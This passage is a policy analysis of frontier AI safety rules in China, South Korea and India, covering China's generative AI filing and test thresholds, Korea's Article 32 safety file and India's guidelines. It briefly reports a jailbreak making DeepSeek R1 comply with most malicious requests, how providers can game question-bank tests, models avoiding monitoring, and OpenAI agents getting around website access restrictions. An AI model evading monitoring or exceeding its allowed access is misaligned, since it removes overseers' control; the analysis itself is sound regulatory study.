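Practice probably differs between provinces. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only forward the documents. Some lawyers believed that the CAC had outsourced testing to other agencies. The process can take several rounds, with the provider retraining the model between them. One lawyer said that a provider cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may spend a long time doing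 so. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

Sabio writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a filing can take several months and has no guaranteed processing time. The guide is from AppInChina, which helps foreign companies launch products in China. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months. Both are commercial sources, so their figures are best treated as planning estimates. Sabio adds that a common cause of delay is a mismatch between the documents and the product, for example when the safety report describes a control that does not work in the test account.

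### Filing a model or registering an application

A company that builds a service on someone else's filed model can usually register the service instead, which is a shorter process. The provincial office handles registration alone, and the Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that registration takes two to three months.

Registration, the shorter route, is open to applications that call a filed model directly. For example, a travel company would register an assistant that sends customers' questions to Alibaba's filed Qwen model through its API. The company can write its own instructions for the model, and the assistant will often still qualify if the model can look up answers in the company's documents. If the company downloads an open-weight Qwen model and runs it on its own servers, it needs a full filing, even if it doesn't change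 the model. Sabio writes that fine-tuning the weights also normally requires a full filing. An application that calls an unfiled overseas model generally cannot register.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. These are the latest official figures, published on 20 November in the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table's earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), all of which report the CAC's numbers.

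| Date | Filed services, cumulative | Registered applications, cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count registered services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). They include on-device phone services such as Apple Intelligence. In September and October the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day, which limits how much time its own staff can have spent on each model.

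Once an application is live, its provider must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. App stores can check this information. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

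### What the provider has to test

The tests come from GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of the final text in 2026. Several of the organisations that drafted the standard must also meet it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

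The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
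- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, breach of privacy and harm to health;
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones.

None of the 31 is expressly about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

Before collecting training data, the provider samples each source, such as a website or a dataset, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content falls under any of the first 29 risks. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the data and keep records of where they came from, including licences, contracts and users' permissions. Data from outside mainland China must be "reasonably combined" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

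The check on personal information is much stricter than the 5% limit. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand contained personal information without either, a sample of 4,000 would pass less than 2% of the time. A provider that trains on large amounts of web text would struggle to pass if officials applied the rule literally. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

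The provider writes its own question banks to test the model. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. It must cover every language and type of content the service offers, and the provider must update it at least monthly. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which it must update every week.

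| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Model outputs, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Model outputs, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
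| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The output tests apply to what the model produces before any filter removes or replaces it. Since the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, a 90% pass rate does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations produces a bad answer.

Both refusal tests are necessary because a model that declined every question would produce almost nothing objectionable and could do very well on the output tests, but it would be useless. The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A provider therefore cannot pass by blocking every mention of politics, and its model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

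### What changed from the 2024 version

The standard replaced *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released in February 2024. The 31 risks, the minimum sizes of the question banks and the pass marks are essentially the same. The earlier document listed separate output checks by hand, by keyword and by classification model (software that sorts content into categories), and the final standard groups the last two together as technical checks.

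The final text leaves out several duties:

- to use only a filed foundation model when building on a third party's model;
- to assess the supply chain for chips and software;
- to have at least three responsible people sign an in-house assessment report;
- to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and biological or chemical weapons.

It also adds a duty for providers to regularly inspect the model for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger), and a requirement that services running on a phone or other device have their own security module. The assessment methods now specify which records an assessor should inspect, how many to sample and which staff to interview.

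Partial compliance has become harder to report. In 2024 a provider could record that it did not meet a requirement, explain why and describe how it would catch up, or show that another method worked equally well. The 2025 methods have no such provision. Each item is rated compliant or non-compliant, although a few are optional. However, the 2025 version puts the assessment methods, including the sample sizes, in an appendix "for reference". The 90% mark for outputs is in the body of the standard, while the refusal marks appear only in that appendix.

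GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended national standard, as the letters GB/T indicate, whereas plain GB standards, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, are mandatory. It still has considerable force because Article 17 requires a security assessment without defining one. The standard's introduction lists support for filing, registration and testing among its purposes, and Sabio calls it the current technical baseline for the assessment. A provider could in theory use different tests, but it would have to persuade officials who already have a checklist. Those officials can withhold the filing number a company needs to serve the Chinese public, which gives it a stronger incentive to follow the standard than most fines would.

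### What a sample of 1,000 can establish

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions that a tester might reasonably ask. It ought to fail, since the mark is 90%. The provider draws 1,000 questions and needs at least 900 acceptable answers. On average it will get 890, but the number varies with the questions drawn. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is

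√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

The model therefore needs a result about one standard deviation above its average, which happens about 17% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model with a true rate of 91% fails about 12% of the time. Larger samples reduce both errors.

| Questions sampled | Chance that an 89% model passes | Chance that a 91% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 6% |
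| 5,000 | 1% | Under 1% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Grading 5,000 answers by hand would take one person about 83 hours at a minute per answer, and that labor would cost very little compared with training a large model. However, the provider would need a question bank larger than the required minimum of 2,000.

The 17% chance of passing applies to one check. If the provider drew new questions for the software check, and the software graded as accurately as a person, the model would pass both checks about 3% of the time. But the standard does not forbid using the same 1,000 questions for both checks, and then the second adds little. It also does not forbid drawing another sample after a failure. With four independent attempts at the manual check, the 89% model has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

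A bigger sample would not make up for the lack of a separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those 50. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on three such risks and still score 92.5% if its other answers were acceptable. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but the test would need far more than 25 questions per risk for those scores to be reliable.

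### How a model can pass and still be unsafe

Tuning a model to the question bank undermines the test more than sampling error does. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to train, but the result is no longer a fair measure if the final test draws on the same questions. If a provider trains on half of its bank, for example, the model might give acceptable answers to 99% of those questions but only 82% of the rest. Its average would be 90.5%, so it would probably pass, although 82% is the better guide to how it will answer new users' questions. The provider could avoid the problem by keeping the final test questions out of training, but the standard does not require this.

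The official tests offer some protection, as long as officials use questions the provider has not seen. It is hard to know how much, because the CAC does not publish its questions. Repeated rounds of testing also weaken the protection, because the provider learns more about the test each time officials reject a model and explain why.

Updates after filing are another weakness. Providers must repeat the in-house assessment after "important" updates, but the standard does not define the word, so a provider can decide that a new version does not qualify. Article 17 also requires a provider to amend its filing when necessary. In September and October 2026 the CAC reported one changed filing, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Some of those services must have updated their models in those two months, but most updates may not have required a change to the filing, or providers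 may not have reported them. The published figures do not show which. Bit Wise did find signs that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with online platforms.

The filing duty for open-weight models falls on companies that may know little about how the developer built the model. The standard calls for records of training data that a company running a downloaded model never saw. The company can document its own fine-tuning data and test the outputs, but it depends on the developer for records of the original data. The 2024 rule on filed foundation models would at least have ensured that someone had submitted the original model to the regulator.

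### Outside tests of models on the filed list

Outside tests suggest that models from companies on the filed list can be cautious about Chinese politics and still easy to misuse. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models came from the makers of Ernie Bot, ChatGLM, Baichuan and DeepSeek, which all have services on the filed list. These models refused much more often than the foreign ones, and their answers were more often inaccurate. The study cannot show how much of the difference is due to the filing, since training data and the companies' own caution could produce the same pattern. But the high refusal rates seem at odds with a standard that allows a model to refuse only 5% of acceptable questions, including some about China's political system.

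In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, published tests of how well DeepSeek's models resist misuse. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek had been on the filed list since at least March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The result does not prove that the filed service was unsafe, because the American testers ran the downloadable weights on their own computers, without any filters that the Chinese service might add. R1-0528 was also released after March, and Sabio gives the filed name only as "DeepSeek", which does not show which version officials tested. The result is still a warning about the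 pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025, which do not depend on how a model responds to jailbreaks.

### Control over release, or over content

Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, argues that regulators have treated the procedure more like licensing than registration, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. But Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that lawyers have seen many companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence before launch.

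Each description fits part of the current system. A company that files its own model faces official testing and can wait months for a number, much as Sheehan describes. A company that registers an application deals only with the provincial office, which is closer to Zhang's account. By October 2026, registrations made up 43% of all entries. The CAC has also had reasons to make filing easier. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was considering full tests only for higher-risk models. In August that year, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' compliance costs.

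For a company's own model, the evidence favours Sheehan. Officials see the model before the public does and can keep it off the Chinese market, a power that neither the European Commission nor any American state has over general-purpose models. Every insider Bit Wise interviewed expected the official tests to focus mainly on content security. The written standard has the same emphasis. Its refusal bank need cover only the 17 risks concerning socialist core values and discrimination, and those risks also account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the main bank must reserve for particular risks. The tests measure what a model will write, and its ability to carry out a complex task on its own does not affect its score.

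The CAC could add tests of dangerous capabilities to its existing filing procedure, since it already has test accounts and can withhold a filing number. These tests would still miss models that a developer uses only internally, launches only abroad or publishes only as weights, because the filing duty does not cover them.

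## Preparing the safety file that South Korea requires

South Korea requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to report on their safety work, but not to wait for approval. Under Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, the developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The procedure has no equivalent of China's filing number. A developer can release its model while still writing the file, and submitting it does not mean officials consider the model safe.

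### Which rules bind

Four layers of rules govern the file.

| Layer | What it settles | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | The duty itself | Binding | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Enforcement Decree, Article 24 | Which systems the duty covers | Binding | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Ministerial notice | How to fulfil the duty, and by when | Binding once adopted | Still a draft in August 2026 |
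| Guidelines | Methods, examples and forms | Not binding | Published 22 January 2026 |

The Act leaves the practical instructions to the notice. The ministry published a first draft in September 2025, but the Act took effect without it, and in August 2026 a draft was again open for comment. On 24 August BSA, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministry to hold the notice back until the study group on the Basic Act had finished and there had been a new consultation on a revised draft. A month later, 민 (2026), in *[서울on] AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다*, a newspaper column, wrote that Korea still had to decide how far companies must open their models to outside bodies, what counts as an incident and when to report one. The notice is therefore best treated as a proposal. The developer of a covered system must already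 submit its results, but the detailed rules on how and when are unsettled.

For now, developers can use the guidelines, which Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes as a reference for complying with the law that the ministry may revise as technology and risks change. Using another method does not in itself break the law, though the developer may have to explain more. BSA complains that the draft notice does not specify how it would fit with these guidelines. In September the ministry was revising its separate guidelines on high-impact AI, according to Seoul Shinmun.

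The decree has also changed little for frontier developers. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes amendments due to take effect on 21 July, including a wider definition of people who have difficulty using AI and a new check on AI products for public procurement. BSA's August comments still give the compute threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) reports that the grace period on investigations and fines will last at least a year, with exceptions for cases such as deaths or grave violations of rights. A support desk offers confidential or anonymous advice, which could help a developer that wants to ask whether its model is covered without drawing attention.

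### Deadlines, and what has changed since 2025

The September 2025 draft set three deadlines for routine submissions, which Baker Botts lists:

- the first results within three months of confirmation that the system is covered;
- an update within one month of a material change or a new risk;
- a report every year after that.

Suppose a developer confirms on 1 March that its model is covered and releases it on 15 March. Its first results would be due on 1 June, 11 weeks after the launch. If the developer gave the model the ability to operate a computer on 10 July, and this counted as a material change, the update would be due by 10 August, a month after the public started using the new version.

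The deadline for the file depends on what "confirmation" means. If developers themselves confirm that their systems are covered, they control when the three months begin and can delay the file by postponing confirmation. A fixed starting point, such as the day training compute passes the threshold, would be harder to manipulate.

The clearest change in the 2026 draft is that it replaces a single incident report due within seven days with a series of reports, the first due within 24 hours. BSA disputes those deadlines at length but does not object to the routine ones. The 2025 periods are a reasonable basis for planning, but they are not law, and the ministry could still change them.

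The 2026 draft also counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets a developer leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to better performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution. This omission could decide whether a developer must prepare a file at all. If a company used 1.04 × 10^26 operations, including 6 × 10^24 on experiments it later abandoned, leaving those out would bring the total down to 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The company could say that none of the abandoned work is in the final model, but an official could reply that the experiments showed its engineers what to avoid.

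### When a customer's changes trigger the duty

Under the draft, a company that brings a model within Article 32 by substantially changing it takes on the whole duty. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and a customer fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the model meets the other two conditions and the fine-tuning counts as a substantial change, the customer, which did only 3% of the training, must prepare the entire file, and the original developer has no obligation.

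BSA's criticism of this rule is convincing. The customer has to document the model but may have no access to its original training data, design or test results. BSA proposes limiting the customer's duty to the risks that its own changes create. But the original developer would still be below the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the risks from the first 97% of the training. A better rule would also require the original developer to give the customer the information needed for the file. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and the model would already be covered before the customer modified it.

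BSA also wants the ministry to say that Article 32 applies to models, not systems. A model is the underlying technology, while a system combines one or more models with other components for a particular use. One language model can be part of hundreds of systems. If the duty applies to systems, a developer might have to prepare separate files for a chatbot and a translation service that run on the same model. A single file for the model would save work, but it might miss dangers that come from a product's tools, such as access to a company's servers. A sensible file would cover the model once and add a short assessment for each product that gives it new tools or access.

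### What a complete file contains

The January guidelines cover who is responsible, how to deal with risks over a system's life, monitoring, incident response and submission, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 2025 draft guidelines also included methods for measuring compute and advice on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A file that dealt with all these topics would contain:

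1. **Coverage.** The compute calculation, the method behind it, anything left out, and the developer's reasoning on the other two conditions.
2. **Responsibility.** The company that owes the duty, the staff in charge and, for a modified model, who did which part of the work.
3. **Risks.** The reasonably foreseeable risks at each stage, from design and training to updates and retirement.
4. **Assessment.** How likely and how severe each risk is, with the tests, the test conditions and the results.
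5. **Reduction.** The safeguards, the results of testing again with them in place, and the risk that remains.
6. **Monitoring.** What the company watches for after release, and who reviews it.
7. **Incident response.** How staff escalate a problem, who can suspend the service and who reports to the ministry.
8. **Versions.** Which version of the model each result applies to, and what has changed since the last submission.

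The guidelines' published topics do not include the version record, but without one, officials could not tell whether last year's test results still apply to the model people are using.

For example, a developer might identify a risk that its model could help someone break into computer networks. It gives the model 200 realistic attack tasks, and the model completes 60. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and repeats the test. This time the model completes four tasks, so the developer reports in the file that the success rate has fallen from 30% to 2%.

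That is a large improvement, but 2% is the rate for a single attempt. An attacker with 50 independent attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, and the company might block the account after the first few. A useful file would therefore state how many attempts the testers made, whether they tried to get round the filter, and how quickly monitoring would detect an attacker who kept trying. A file with only the two percentages could be perfectly accurate and still mislead the ministry.

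Deciding which risks to list is hard. The draft notice defines risk as the possibility of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, together with its potential severity. BSA points out that the constitution's fundamental rights include equality, privacy, free expression, reputation and property. On that reading, almost anything that can go wrong with a chatbot is a risk. The draft also defines an incident partly as a risk that has occurred, so a developer that listed inaccurate answers as a risk might have to report an incident every time its chatbot made a mistake. BSA warns that companies would respond by assessing fewer risks.

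BSA would solve this by limiting reportable incidents to death, serious injury or major property damage. This would work for incident reports, but BSA also wants "risk" defined this narrowly, which would be a mistake if it kept early signs of danger out of the file. For example, the ministry should know if a model tries to avoid monitoring during a test, even if nobody is injured. The notice could keep a broad definition for the file and a narrow one for incident reports.

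### The AI safety institute's part

Under the Act, the file goes to the minister, not to Korea's AI safety institute. Article 12 makes the institute responsible for analysing risks, developing standards and technology for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Those tasks do not include approving models. The ministry could ask the institute for technical advice on a file, and probably should, since checking claims about a frontier model takes specialists.

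In June 2026 the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to share methods for evaluating high-risk uses and to develop tests suited to the Korean language and society, 민 reports. By October it was building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. But the agreement is voluntary, and Article 32 does not oblige other developers to let the institute test their models. The public may also learn little from the institute's work, because its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in January 2025 that it would not disclose evaluation results, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*.

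Money is another limit. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won next year on AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust, according to figures a lawmaker obtained (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The safety budget is less than 1% of what the science minister estimates the chips to train one model comparable to Mythos would cost. The institute does not need to train such a model to test one, but the ministry will have to rely heavily on evidence from developers.

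### How the file compares with European and American documents

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice divides the material between two documents. The safety and security framework covers the whole company. It explains how the company assesses severe risks, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The model report applies the framework to a particular model and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

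California's SB 53 has a similar division. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and then a shorter transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's amended RAISE Act will impose very similar duties.

| Item | South Korea | EU Code of Practice | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submission or publication | Three months after confirmation, in the 2025 draft | Model report normally due by the time the model goes on the market | Transparency report due by the time of release |
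| Updates | One month after a material change or new risk, and yearly, in the 2025 draft | Framework reviewed yearly; reports on the most capable models generally updated at least every six months | Framework reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Readers | The minister | The EU's AI Office; summaries published where needed to assess or reduce risk | The public, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
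| Outside evaluation | Not required by Article 32 | Required, with exceptions | Developer must describe its use of outside evaluators, but the law does not require a test |

The most obvious weakness of South Korea's requirement is its timing. A European model report can influence whether a company releases a model, because the company has to justify that decision in writing. A Korean file that arrives weeks after the launch can lead only to corrections, which may come too late if the developer has published the model's weights. The EU Code also allows some delay, letting a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

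Article 32 also requires developers to reduce risks but doesn't specify by how much. A company could cut a grave risk by a tenth and truthfully report a reduction. The EU Code avoids this by having companies set limits in advance on the risk they will accept. Companies can choose generous limits, but the AI Office can then ask why. The Korean notice could adopt the same approach without changing the Act.

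*유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, the Korean institute's guide by 최, 송 and colleagues, explains that a provider that does not use the Code may find it harder to prove that it has met its duties under the AI Act. The guide lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the developers most likely to need a Korean safety file have therefore already promised the EU more than Article 32 requires.

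In California, a large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes, so outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. A former employee or journalist who finds that it skipped a promised test can point to the text. In South Korea, only officials would know what the company had promised. A company may describe an unsolved weakness more frankly to a ministry in confidence than on its website, but that helps only if officials can understand the description and act on it.

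California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Korean drafts have no clear equivalent for a model that its developer uses only in-house.

Illinois will go further than either state on outside scrutiny by requiring audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company did the work it claims, such as running the tests in its framework on the version it released. It does not replace testing the model, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. South Korea could add such an audit to the yearly report, which would make the ministry less dependent on the developer's word.

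### Whether to narrow Article 32 or extend it

BSA accepts the idea of a safety duty for the largest models but wants it narrower, clearer and later. It argues for delay because the study group may change the compute threshold, whether the duty applies to models or systems, and who bears it. Companies would then have built their procedures around rules that no longer applied. BSA takes part in the study group, and several BSA members could owe the duty. An earlier BSA submission shows that it had already asked in December 2025 for all the obligations in Articles 31 to 36 to be postponed.

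Estimates of xAI's training compute cast doubt on the ministry's statement in January that no system yet met the conditions. Waiting would do little harm if that statement were correct. Each month of delay also leaves developers without binding instructions for a duty they already have. The ministry could adopt the deadlines and the contents of the file now and leave the disputed definitions until the study group has finished.

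ITIF goes further and argues that parliament should remove compute from Article 32 because it does not reliably predict risk. The AI safety institute would instead test systems after deployment in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would help detect a hospital system that makes more mistakes with real patients than it did in trials, but it is a poor way to deal with frontier risks. A test of medical software would not reveal that the underlying model can help attack a power grid, and by the time the institute tested a model with published weights, thousands of people might have copied it. Publishing the findings would still be a clear improvement on a confidential file.

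Some members of parliament want to extend the law. Kim Sung-won's bill on designating high-risk models, introduced on 3 August, would let the state act before anything has gone wrong. The bill would be most useful if a designated developer had to submit an Article 32 file regardless of how much compute was used to train its model. But if a model is below the compute threshold, its developer has no file to send officials before they decide whether to designate the model.

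On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues introduced a bill on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It would require companies to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems. 안 reports that by 7 August, seven of the nine recent bills to amend the Basic Act were with the responsible parliamentary committee and the other two were still open for public comment.

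The agent bill would cover a danger that Article 32 largely misses. An agent built on a small model can delete a company's records or send money to the wrong account, and no developer would have to write a safety file about it. Keeping agents within their limits is difficult. 민 describes how OpenAI's agents got around access restrictions on government websites to collect public data. A company could meet a duty to set limits by writing them into the agent's instructions, which the agent might not follow. Blocking forbidden actions in the software around the agent would be safer, and the bill would be stronger if it required companies to test those blocks before release.

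## Testing a model where the law does not yet require it: India, Brazil and the UAE

A developer can launch a frontier model in India, Brazil or the UAE without showing the government any test results. Before such a launch, developers therefore do most of their testing in their home countries, for their own purposes or for American, British and European officials.

### India's permission rule of March 2024

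India briefly went further, asking online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. The IT ministry, MeitY, made the request in an advisory on 1 March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that a minister called unlawful. MeitY also told platforms to label the models' output as possibly unreliable and to report back within 15 days. The advisory set no test or standard of reliability, so companies could not know what they had to do to get permission.

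Start-ups protested. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, wrote on social media that the permission rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirements to obtain permission and submit a report.

The advisory's legal basis was weak from the start. It gave the ministry's reading of existing law, and neither the Information Technology Act nor the rules under it require permission to release an AI model. The ministry's main leverage was the immunity that Section 79 of the Act gives online intermediaries for content posted by others, which a platform can lose if it neglects its duties. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) later concluded that this immunity appears not to cover many AI systems that generate or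 modify content. If so, the ministry cannot threaten the companies behind those systems with losing it. But a court could hold them directly responsible for unlawful output, which may give them a stronger reason to test their models than the advisory did.

### What the 2025 guidelines ask for

The guidelines, written by a committee that MeitY appointed in July 2025, take the opposite approach to the first advisory. They advise against mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless these are necessary, and recommend regulating the uses of AI through existing laws and sectoral regulators rather than regulating the technology itself. The committee also argues that regulators have limited capacity and that India should base its rules on evidence of actual harm there.

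Under India's guidelines, developers and deployers should adopt voluntary codes and standards, set up a complaints procedure, and publish transparency reports on the risk of harm in the Indian context. They may give the sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. The guidelines do not specify which tests a report should cover or require it to appear before release. A developer that ignores these recommendations breaks no law, but it may miss out on the incentives that the committee proposes, such as government endorsement, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. It may also face difficult questions from competitors, campaigners or a parliamentary committee.

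Ravindran and colleagues include loss of control and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among their six categories of risk, and they warn that advanced systems might secretly coordinate with one another. But for loss of control they propose human approval at critical points, automatic circuit breakers, monitoring and audit trails, which mostly concern an organisation already running the system. They also expect some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures. Waiting for evidence works for biased hiring software, because a regulator can learn from early cases, but it works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, where the first case may be a disaster.

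### India's safety institute and the tests so far

The guidelines assign the testing of AI systems to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which MeitY announced in January 2025. It is meant to be a hub connecting the ministry with companies and research institutions. The guidelines call it "recently established", but in February 2026 PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, still listed it among the institutions the guidelines recommend establishing. The ministry advertised for a director in May, and in November Mint's *AI governance* reported that efforts to make the institute operational were under way. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* quoted officials as saying that an AI safety institute was "being considered".

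The institute does not appear to have published a test of any frontier model. In *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square initiative writes that India cannot yet test such models for itself. He adds that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing models before they reach Indian users.

Some of the tools are further along than the institution. The government's IndiaAI Mission has selected five safety projects, listed in AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. One of them, Anvil, is a tool for penetration testing of language models, a form of red-teaming. AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, is preparing IndicLLMSuite, a set of tests of safety and capability in Indian conditions. Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* raises the question,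 for instance, of whether models built in Western societies would recognise common Indian frauds or suspicious requests involving Aadhaar, the national identity number.

The most active official testing is at CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, but its purpose is to use AI models to find flaws in other software. Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* describes a platform, built over six months, that has begun finding vulnerabilities in leading public-sector companies. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that the agency's "AI war room" was working with models 60–70% as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 (Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*). He described the work as a dry run for when India gets the stronger models.

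This helps officials decide what to patch, but it does not show how easily a user could get a model to help with an attack, or whether the model stays within its limits when it works alone. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a model that finds 65% of the flaws another model finds may miss the ones that matter most.

### What companies promised in Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration encouraged companies to commit voluntarily to transparency, safety research and multilingual evaluation, according to ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore. The most specific result for developers was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover sharing aggregated findings about how people use AI and improving evaluation in more languages and cultural settings.

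Better multilingual tests would be useful to India, but neither commitment concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and neither gives Indian officials access to a model before release. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had promised more, agreeing to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) argue against the view that the Delhi summit neglected frontier risks. Ravindran chaired the guidelines committee and co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he knows what the participants discussed, but he is also defending his own work.

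### A return to pre-release vetting

India may soon return to the idea it dropped in 2024. On 23 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that a law was now needed. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* calls this a visible shift, since Krishnan had said as recently as December 2025 that the government was not planning such a law.

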